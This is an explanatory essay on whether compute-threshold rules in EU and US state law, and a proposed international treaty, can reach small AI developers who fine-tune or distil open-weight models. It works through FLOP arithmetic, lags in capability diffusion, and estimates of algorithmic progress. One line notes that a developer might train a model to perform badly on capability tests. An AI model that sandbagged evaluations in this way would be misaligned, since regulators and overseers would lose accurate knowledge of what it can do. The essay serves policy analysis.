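# Whether compute-based governance can reach dangerous AI developers with little compute

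## Compute rules and what a small developer can train

Compute-based governance regulates artificial intelligence through the hardware developers use to build it. "Compute" means both the chips and the number of arithmetic operations they carry out, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Legislators place duties on developers whose training runs exceed a set number of FLOP, called a training-compute threshold. Regulators also restrict who may buy or rent advanced chips, and some want cloud companies to check the identity of customers who rent them.

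California's 2025 law applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Suppose someone downloads a publicly available model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They rent eight data-centre chips and, in about four hours, train the model further on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of text about breaking into computer networks. The job takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a two-millionth of the Californian threshold, and costs perhaps a hundred dollars. None of the threshold laws described below would require that person to file anything.

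Most people who adapt models this way are harmless, but a few may be careless or hostile. Legislators wrote the compute thresholds for much larger developers.

### Why regulators chose compute

A developer needs data, algorithms and compute to train a model. People can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but chips are physical goods that someone has to make, ship, house and power. Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers use, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines TSMC needs for its most advanced production. A government that wants to know where large amounts of computing power are going therefore has only a few companies to ask.

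The law-journal article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives several reasons for basing rules on compute. Nobody can train a model without it. Compute is measurable, so a law can set a numerical threshold. Developers can estimate their compute use before training because they have to budget for it, and outsiders can check it afterwards. Because a frontier run costs millions of dollars and usually needs specialised hardware, a high threshold does not affect small companies, universities or individual researchers. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) relies on a similar list from work by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler.

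Compute rules therefore spare small developers by design. Supporters count this as a merit, which it is as long as small developers can't build anything very dangerous.

Compute is also only a proxy for what a model can do. Under the "scaling laws", a model's average prediction error falls quite smoothly as training compute rises, but its practical abilities are harder to predict. The law-journal article gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, whose early versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Either way, a FLOP count alone doesn't show how dangerous a model is, and the article recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. *Recital 111*, in the preamble to the EU's AI Act, likewise describes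 cumulative training compute as one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities.

### From FLOP to chips

Training means adjusting a model's parameters until its predictions fit the data. Inference means running the finished model to answer a request. A single request needs a tiny fraction of the compute used for training, though the total across a service with hundreds of millions of users can exceed the compute used for training. The thresholds below concern training, so a company doesn't cross one by serving more customers.

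For a language model, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from the way training works. To make a prediction for one token, the chips do roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again, another 4. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. (Some newer models use only part of their parameters for each token. For those, N is the number in use.)

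The other way to estimate the same quantity is to multiply the number of chips by their working speed and the time they ran. The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose models. An EU study, the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, also covers both, and warns that estimates are difficult for complex architectures and that the methods still need standardising.

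The hardware method gives a convenient unit. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that went on sale in 2022, has a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second at the precision common in training. Chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, and 40% of peak is a reasonable assumption for a competent team. Thirty days are 2,592,000 seconds, so:

989 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 0.40 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.03 × 10^21 FLOP

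A chip-month here means about 10^21 FLOP, roughly the work one H100 can do in a month. The hardware needed to do that work varies, because amateurs often get less out of an H100 and Nvidia's later chips do more than twice as much in the same time.

The legal thresholds convert easily. 10^23 FLOP is about 100 chip-months, 10^25 is about 10,000 and 10^26 is about 100,000.

A small developer here means one with anything from a single consumer graphics card to a few hundred data-centre chips. Eight H100s would take about a year to reach 10^23 FLOP and more than a century to reach 10^25. With 300 H100s, reaching 10^23 would take ten days, and matching the training compute of GPT-3, a 2020 model from one of the world's best-funded laboratories, would take about a month. Reaching 10^25 would still take almost three years, and 10^26 nearly 28 years. A small developer training from scratch can therefore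 produce a respectable model but has no realistic prospect of reaching the higher thresholds.

Few small developers train a model from scratch, though. Many start with an open-weight model, whose maker has published its trained parameters ("weights") so that anyone can run or alter it on their own hardware. They can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change what it does. The hacking example above used fine-tuning and took about 0.04 chip-months, which shows how little compute adaptation can take once someone else has trained the original model. Small developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it picks up some of the stronger model's abilities. They don't need the stronger model's weights to do this if its owner sells access to it.

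### The laws and their thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it. The following laws remain, either in force or enacted.

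| Law | Compute test | Revenue test | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 FLOP (about 10,000 chip-months) creates a presumption that the model qualifies | None | Notify the EU's AI Office, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10^23 FLOP (about 100 chip-months), as an indicator in non-binding guidelines | None | Keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of training data; some exemptions for open-source models |
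| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP (about 100,000 chip-months) | Over $500 million a year for the full duties | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports; report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | More than 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million a year for the full duties | Much as in California, with incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement filed with the state |
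| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | More than 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million a year for the full duties | File a disclosure statement from 2027; publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly outside audit from 2028 |

The two European thresholds serve different purposes. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent. Designation is the only rule in the table that could place a model trained on modest hardware under the heaviest duties, but someone has to notice the model first.

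The lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, it applies to models that generate language, or images or video from text, and corresponds roughly to a model of one billion parameters trained on a large dataset. By the formula, that dataset would have to be very large, about 17 trillion tokens. Many developers exceed this threshold. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of models, had identified at least 201 models above it when the guidelines came out in 2025, and another 126 that might be.

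The duties at that level are mostly paperwork, such as technical documentation. As the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* explain, the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A firm with 300 chips and a product to sell in Europe would have reason to comply, but a hostile developer seems less likely to do so.

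California, New York and Illinois now use nearly identical definitions. New York closely followed the Californian text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), when it rewrote its RAISE Act in 2026. The rewrite, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also removed the original act's clause on distilled models. Illinois was third, and its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* (2026). McDonald Hopkins expects the act to affect companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

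In all three states, a developer that passes 10^26 FLOP but earns less than $500 million must still publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But in New York's text and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one apply only to large frontier developers, those above the revenue threshold. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train a frontier model and fail to report an accident without facing those fines.

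The state laws impose nothing on developers whose models stay below 10^26 FLOP, whatever their revenue. The definitions count fine-tuning toward that total, but a fine-tuning job that takes a fraction of a chip-month adds very little. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reads the New York act as leaving out companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. The EU guidelines similarly leave out many people who modify models. Under their indicative test, a modifier becomes a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

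California's legislators wrote in the findings of SB 53 that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They also wrote that those companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed. A state department must review the act's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the stated aim is to keep "frontier model" applying to models at the frontier. As frontier training runs grow, the review is therefore more likely to raise the compute threshold than to lower it.

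### The facts in dispute

People who accept this arithmetic still draw different conclusions. Some think regulating the largest training runs is enough. Others would lower the thresholds to cover smaller developers, and a third group thinks compute is the wrong measure for small developers. The disagreement is partly about values, but a good deal of it is about facts.

The thresholds in the state laws are roughly right if a dangerous model takes 100,000 chip-months to train, but a thousand times too high if it takes 100. The amount needed also falls as training methods improve. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training compute every nine months. At that pace, a result that takes 10,000 chip-months today would take about 625 in three years, or two months' work for 300 H100s. Those estimates are averages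 over image classifiers and language models, and may not hold for the particular abilities that worry people. The same article reports that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. So a small developer may match today's leading models fairly soon and still be far behind the leading models of that time.

Small developers who fine-tune or distil need a stronger model to start from, usually one made by a large developer. Rules on large developers might therefore affect small ones indirectly, for instance by changing which models the large developers publish or whom they let query them. This works less well for weights that have already been widely downloaded, and not at all for a developer who can get what they want by training a small specialised model from scratch.

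Small developers are also easier to detect when they rent hardware than when they own it. Renting eight H100s normally leaves an account, a payment and a record of use with a cloud company, which could in principle check the customer's identity or notice unusual activity. Someone who trains a model on their own graphics card leaves little record beyond the shop receipt.

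## The view that regulating large training runs is enough

Defenders of high thresholds think lawmakers should aim compute rules at the largest training runs and deliberately leave out small developers. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, make the general case for governing AI through chips. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, consider what a threshold can and can't do, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* covers the legal side. Lennart Heim, a compute policy researcher, co-wrote all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers would be.

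On this view, compute rules need to cover only large training runs, but governments may still need other kinds of rules. Sastry and colleagues say that compute rules couldn't reliably reach the hardware needed to build or run dangerous low-compute models, and that governments would need other policies for those models. Heim and Koessler say that most legal requirements on AI shouldn't depend on training compute. Criminal law, for example, applies to someone who breaks into a hospital's network, whatever hardware they used.

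There are three main arguments for regulating only the largest training runs. New dangerous abilities should appear first in those runs, which gives everyone else some warning. Small developers mostly build on large developers' models, so rules on large developers affect small ones too. And a high compute threshold avoids burdening the many firms, universities and hobbyists who pose little risk.

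### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler describe the threshold as an "initial filter". Because compute is easy to measure but only a rough proxy for risk, they want the threshold to trigger fairly light duties, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model for dangerous abilities. The test results would determine which safeguards the developer needs. If the model proves harmless, the developer could drop any precautions it took in the meantime.

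Other laws also use size as a proxy for risk. The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A platform that large may be harmless, but counting its users is easier than measuring harm.

A regulator could instead test every model and ignore compute, but it can't test a model before training, good tests are expensive, and failing to find an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. A developer might also train a model to do badly on the tests. Compute is harder to cheat on, according to Heim and Koessler, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold generally ends up with a weaker model. That is true of training from scratch, but a developer who starts from an open-weight model benefits from the compute someone else used to train it.

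Heim and Koessler would leave fine-tuning out of the FLOP count because it usually takes around 1% of the compute of the original training run, and counting it would mean measuring every modified version again. They accept that fine-tuning and similar improvements can raise a model's abilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. They therefore suggest testing models with those improvements already made, and perhaps setting the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin. A regulator worried about models at 10^26 FLOP would then set the threshold at 10^25.

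### Why large developers should get there first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model of how abilities spread. A developer spends i dollars on training compute. Hardware prices determine how many operations b that money buys, so b = f_h(i). The quality of the training methods determines the performance p that those operations produce, so p = f_a(b). Together:

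p = f_a(f_h(i))

Pilz and colleagues assume that a model gains some practical ability, "Capability X", once its performance passes a certain level. Performance here means a technical score, such as how accurately the model predicts text.

Chips get cheaper and methods improve, so both functions rise over time. As a result, the cost of reaching Capability X falls and more developers can afford it, which the paper calls the access effect. For example, training a model to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Each developer's existing budget also buys better performance, which the paper calls the performance effect.

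A hypothetical example shows how the two effects work together. Suppose Capability X takes 200,000 chip-months with today's methods, and a frontier company has 100,000 available. After a tenfold improvement in efficiency, X takes 20,000 chip-months, and the company can develop it. After a second tenfold improvement, X takes 2,000, and a mid-sized firm with 3,000 available can develop it too. After a third, X takes 200, which a small developer with 300 H100s can manage in about 20 days. By then, the frontier company's 100,000 chip-months can do as much as 100 million could at the start, so it has probably developed capabilities well beyond X.

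The model rests on three simplifying assumptions: budgets stay constant, everyone gets efficiency improvements at the same time, and developers have only the abilities of models they train themselves. The first two understate the lead of large developers. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing for GPT-3 in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. The leading companies also now keep many of their best methods secret.

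The third simplification matters more for small developers. If someone publishes the weights of a model with Capability X, or a thief leaks them, a small developer can download the model that day instead of waiting until training one takes only 200 chip-months. Pilz and colleagues warn that publishing weights spreads a model's abilities immediately and irreversibly.

The leader's advantage can also shrink when performance on a task nears its maximum. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute barely improves them and small developers have caught up. Pilz and colleagues think most dangerous abilities will first appear in large general-purpose models, though they allow that some may appear first in specialised ones.

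Even where the model is right, its conclusion is about who comes first. Someone who wants to break into a water company's systems needs an AI model good enough to do it, whether or not a better one exists elsewhere. The better model helps the water company only if somebody uses it for defence. The argument for regulating only the largest runs is therefore strong if danger depends on being ahead of everyone else, but weaker if a fixed level of ability is enough to do serious damage.

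### Reaching small developers through large ones

A company that makes a strong model can control how small developers use it by keeping the weights private and selling access over the internet, since it can then refuse requests and close accounts. It loses that control if it publishes the weights.

A duty on the large company can therefore change which models small developers can build on. Suppose a law requires the company to test how dangerous its model becomes after hostile fine-tuning. The company finds that a few hours of extra training produce a capable hacking assistant, so it keeps the weights private. Small developers then have a weaker model to start from, although none of them has dealt with a regulator.

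Present laws do this only partly. Europe requires companies to reduce systemic risks, which could give a company a reason to withhold a model's weights. California, New York and Illinois mostly require companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, so a company could comply and still release a dangerous model.

The original model also has to be above the threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, and reports that no known model had exceeded 10^26 at the time of writing. By those figures, one of the largest models anyone could download then was above the European threshold but below the one the three states have since adopted. The article suggests a lower threshold for open-weight models, at least for some duties, because other people can train them further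 and nobody can withdraw them. None of the laws in the table above sets a lower threshold for such models, and the EU exempts some open-source models from part of its paperwork.

### Whom a high threshold spares

Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from compute rules because they worry about privacy, economic costs and the power that governments would gain by controlling access to computers. Their estimates for 2022 suggest that a narrow rule can avoid most of these problems, since data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced that year and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

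Cost separates large developers from small ones fairly well too. Heim and Koessler assume an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, a price they call optimistic. At that price, 100,000 chip-months cost about $130 million, and a company that can spend this on one training run can also afford some lawyers and safety testers. A university group that rents eight H100s for about $10,000 a month may not have any lawyers or safety testers.

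Lower thresholds would also increase regulators' workload. Only two models exceeded 10^23 FLOP in 2017, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, compared with the 200 or more mentioned above. The article concluded that smaller general-purpose models had not yet posed extreme risks, so a lower threshold was unwarranted "at this time".

That conclusion will need to be rechecked repeatedly, because better training methods let developers do more with the same compute. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that this gives regulators a reason to lower a threshold, so that it stays aimed at the same level of ability, but also a reason to raise it, so that it doesn't cover more and more small firms.

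### How much warning there is

If large developers reach dangerous abilities first, the practical question is how long everyone else has before small developers get them too. Some measurements of this delay exist for abilities that spread through open-weight models.

According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Epoch AI put the gap at 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had earlier estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

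A separate calculation gives a similar answer. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis to find when a closed model first matched each open one. In its data from 17 June, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60.

The lag may have shortened since then. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) wrote in August that open models had just had a breakout two months. They judged GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks (multi-step jobs a model does by itself) that customers pay closed-model companies for. This is an overall judgement by analysts and doesn't replace Epoch's figure, but it is a reason not to count on a full four-month lag.

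The lag also varies between abilities. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. The lag for hacking could be longer or shorter than the average. If open-weight developers tune their models to do well on public tests, the scores understate the true lag.

An open-weight model may still be too big for a home computer. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 500 gigabytes when compressed to four bits per parameter. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, so a small developer can run it on one rented server. A good gaming card has perhaps 24 or 32 gigabytes, which is enough for an uncompressed model with 8 billion parameters, at 16 gigabytes. Much smaller models must therefore have the ability before someone can use it on one card.

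There is less evidence on how long small models take to match large ones. The software-industry analyst firm RedMonk (2026) looked at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both open and closed models had effectively solved it by about April 2024. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters scored 15% in July 2023, and a Granite model with 8 billion scored 93% in May 2026. On this test, then, small models were about two years behind large ones at most. The delay could be much shorter, since another small model may have done as well before Granite. GSM8K is also an old and much-practised test, and a small model that passes it may still be far behind a large one at long, complicated jobs like breaking into a network.

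### A worked timeline

Suppose a company releases a closed model on 1 January 2027 that can break into a type of industrial control system that no earlier model could. Open-weight models would gain the same ability about four months later, based on Epoch's estimate of the lag. A model that fits on one gaming card would follow up to two years later, as on the mathematics test.

| Period | Who can use the ability | What defenders could do |
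|---|---|---|
| Before 1 January 2027 | The company and anyone it lets in | Test the model, warn the equipment makers, start fixing the flaws it finds |
| January to April 2027 | The company's customers, within its safeguards | Block suspicious accounts, use the model to search for more flaws, send out fixes |
| May 2027 to spring 2029 at the latest | Anyone who can rent or buy a server with eight data-centre chips | Finish installing fixes, replace equipment that can't be fixed, ask cloud companies to look out for misuse |
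| After that | Anyone with a good gaming card | Rely on the fixes already made, and on better models for detecting attacks |

The second date matters most for small developers as defined here. Someone with one graphics card might have to wait until 2029, but someone who can rent eight H100s gets the ability in May 2027. Fine-tuning a very large model takes more memory than running it, though a group with a few dozen chips could probably do it.

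Four months is enough time for some responses. A software company can release a fix in days or weeks. A water company may take much longer to install it, especially if it has to shut down a plant. New legislation would probably come too late. New York, for example, rewrote its RAISE Act in 2026, and the act doesn't take effect until January 2027.

The period before release could add to the warning time. Under the EU's AI Act, as Heim and Koessler describe it, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks if its model crosses the compute threshold or is going to. Since developers plan their compute in advance, the notice could arrive well before the model is finished. The Commission would then know that somebody is training a large model, but not that the model will be able to break into industrial control systems, because nobody has tested it yet.

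### Foreign developers and unverified numbers

Some large developers, such as the Chinese companies behind GLM and Kimi, are outside the reach of American and European law. If a law leads Meta to keep a model's weights private, a small developer in Ohio can download a Chinese model instead. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that data centres could move to countries with fewer rules.

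Defenders can reply that very few companies can carry out the largest runs, and most of them depend on the same chip supply chain. Governments can negotiate with these companies or restrict the chips they buy. But Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that restrictions encourage smuggling and give China a stronger reason to build its own supply chain.

I think this objection weakens the argument about indirect control more than the argument about warning. As long as closed models from regulated companies are a few months ahead, tests on those models can show what is coming, wherever the open-weight version is eventually made. If an unregulated company took the lead, that warning would be lost too.

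Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, examined the EU's act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary arrangements, and found no independent technical means of checking the compute that developers report. A large developer could therefore understate its compute. Defenders of the view can reply that cloud companies already record chip use to bill their customers. Those records would help with rented chips, but a company that trains in its own data centre has no outside cloud provider to keep them.

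### Published weights and wasted warnings

Once people have downloaded a model, a regulator can't get it back. The best reply is that rules on large developers take effect earlier, while a developer is still deciding whether to publish a model. Pilz and colleagues suggest that companies share the weights of advanced models only with responsible researchers instead of publishing them, so that outsiders can still examine the models. This wouldn't affect models that are already public, but defenders can at least download those too and prepare for what the models can do.

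Old models can still improve. If better fine-tuning is worth a 20-fold increase in training compute, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26. Heim and Koessler expect such gains to be limited, and doubt that they will let a model skip several generations. Newer models will benefit from the same techniques, so the old model probably won't catch up with the frontier. But it could still become dangerous months or years after anyone last tested it.

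Finally, the warning helps only if somebody acts on it. Pilz and colleagues call the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible people the "critical period", and list several ways it could be wasted. A company may not notice what its model can do until after release. It may also have little commercial reason to build defences for others, in which case a government would have to pay for them. Some defences, such as software that acts on its own inside a sensitive network, need legal permission. In some fields, possibly including biotechnology, attackers may keep the advantage even against defenders with better models.

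The laws above mainly require developers to inform regulators and the public, and in Europe also to reduce the risks of their own models. They don't require anyone to help the water company install its fixes before May.

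## The view that limits can be lowered until they reach small developers

If nobody can be sure that defenders will use a warning, governments could try to stop anyone from training the dangerous model. That would require far lower compute limits than current laws set, and rules for hardware that a small developer might own. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty with both in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley that wants a global halt to the development of more capable general-purpose AI.

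The draft is mainly concerned with superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and much less with a hacker who rents eight chips. It lowers the limits far enough to reach small developers because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and because the amount keeps falling.

### What the treaty would forbid

The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries and run its technical agency. The draft has three limits on compute. The costs below use the rental price of $1.80 an hour from the previous section.

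| Training compute | Rule above this amount | Chip-months | Rental cost | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Inspectors must approve and may monitor the run | 10 | $13,000 | 19 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on fine-tuning an existing model | 100 | $130,000 | 6 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training, apart from authorised exceptions | 1,000 | $1.3 million | 5 years |

Any group of connected or co-located chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be housed in a registered, monitored building. The times in the last column are calculated for 16 H100s, which supply 16 chip-months of computing per month. Scher and colleagues estimate shorter times, about a week for 10^22 FLOP and two years for 10^24. They assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles their speed, and run at 50% of peak speed instead of 40%. Together, these assumptions make each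 chip two and a half times as fast.

A developer with 300 H100s, who could reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over three months, would come under these rules. The person in the first section who fine-tuned a model on hacking texts would not need approval. That job took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, 1/250 of the lowest limit in the table. The rented chips would be in a monitored data centre, but the draft allows training below 10^22 FLOP without oversight.

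### Why each part needs the others

The ban on large training runs is hard to enforce unless inspectors know where the chips are. The limit on unmonitored clusters is meant to make an illegal run too slow to be worth attempting. Scher and colleagues set that limit at 16 chips partly because smaller clusters are hard to find. They think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to locate, are unsure about 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. Developers could also weaken a limit on cluster size by spreading training over many small sites.

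The separate limit on fine-tuning deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of those models' weights were public, so a treaty couldn't recall them. Without this lower limit, a developer could legally use almost another 10^24 FLOP to improve one of these models.

The draft would restrict research because better training methods let developers do more with the same chips. The restrictions would cover work that makes general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, and work on faster AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Restricting research alone wouldn't be enough either, since a company could still build a stronger model by using known methods on more chips.

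The coalition could also lower its limits. In an emergency, the head of the technical agency could change them immediately, but the change would need American and Chinese approval to last beyond thirty days. The physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) likewise proposes an international agency that can lower a compute limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if that becomes safe.

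### Why the limits apply to training

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks what could make such a treaty unworkable before governments want one. He is also at MIRI and co-wrote the draft treaty, so he is describing the weak points of a proposal he supports. He thinks compute limits work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters to train and any model someone can train below the limit is harmless.

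He argues that restraining training is much easier than restraining inference. A frontier model might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch every small cluster capable of running it. Its owner also could not prove to other countries that every copy was gone. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and training normally leaves many copies on different machines.

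Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to cause catastrophic harm, even if it is harmless on release. This definition makes sense for small developers, because fine-tuning is the kind of work they have the compute to do. But it makes his second condition harder to meet, because a regulator would have to know what a model could do after someone else modified it.

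The treaty also depends on existing models being safe enough to leave in use. Scher and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that existing models didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. The GLM and Kimi models discussed in the previous section came out later, so anyone proposing the treaty now would need to reassess this.

### How quickly the limits wear out

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. If a capability takes C₀ FLOP today and the requirement falls r-fold a year, then after t years it takes:

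C(t) = C₀ / r^t

Suppose the treaty takes effect on 1 January 2028, when the least demanding dangerous model takes 10^24 FLOP to train. Somebody has 16 H100s in an office, which is legal and unmonitored. The table shows how much compute it would take to train the same model later, and how long the 16 chips would need to do it, if research carried on as before.

| Date | 3-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 60-fold a year |
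|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | 10^24 FLOP, 5 years | 10^24 FLOP, 5 years | 10^24 FLOP, 5 years |
| January 2029 | 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP, 21 months | 10^23 FLOP, 6 months | 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP, 1 month |
| January 2030 | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, 7 months | 10^22 FLOP, 19 days | 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP, half a day |

Two years of 60-fold progress may be unrealistic, but even the slowest rate would be a problem, because by January 2030 the office could train the model in seven months.

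The coalition could lower the cluster limit. With 3-fold progress a year, keeping the same protection would mean lowering it from 16 chips to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and roughly half a chip after three. The draft gives countries 120 days to register every cluster above the limit, but its appendix projects that registering the 16-chip clusters would take until the second year, by which time the limit would need to be about two chips. It also projects that authorities would never register sites with a single H100.

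Without research restrictions, governments can keep lowering the limits for only a few years. According to Barnett, compute-based governance would probably be infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. If such a card does a tenth of the work of an H100, it performs about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. Starting from 10^24 FLOP, the training requirement would have to fall about 800-fold before the card could train such a model in a year. That would take about six years if the requirement falls 3-fold a year, three years at 10-fold and less than two at 60-fold, assuming the card has enough memory.

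Scher and colleagues don't propose lowering the limit that far. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

### Where the 3-fold and 60-fold estimates come from

The lower figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They gathered more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text used to measure how well a model predicts the next word, and fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold reduction per year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold reduction per year.

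Other estimates are close to that. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares it with a guess of 4-fold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a price-based estimate of about 3-fold.

The higher figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft treaty. He used models from 2023 to 2025 and their scores on the Artificial Analysis index. For each score, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model, to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. The median estimate was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average using his subjective weights was 60-fold. For the following year he expected about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

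The two studies cover different years and measure different things. Ho and colleagues looked at pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Scher's figures include later stages, such as training a model to reason through a problem before it answers. His calculation also concerns developers who are catching up to a level someone else has already reached, as small developers usually are.

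Neither number is very reliable. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and found estimates ranging from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Companies often don't publish their training compute, and tests become too easy within a few years, so some trend lines are based on only a handful of models. One such trend line implied 30,000-fold a year. Developers may also tune newer models to the tests, which would make progress look faster than it is. Ho's earlier model assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill criticized this assumption and argued that the true rate could be up to nine times slower.

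Ho's best guess is that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. At 2-fold a year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^23 in a little over three years. At 50-fold a year, the same drop would happen in about seven months.

Ho thinks much of the improvement comes from better training data, including text produced by stronger models. He gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the original. If many of the recent gains come from learning from stronger models, a ban on training such models would slow further gains, because developers would have no better models to learn from.

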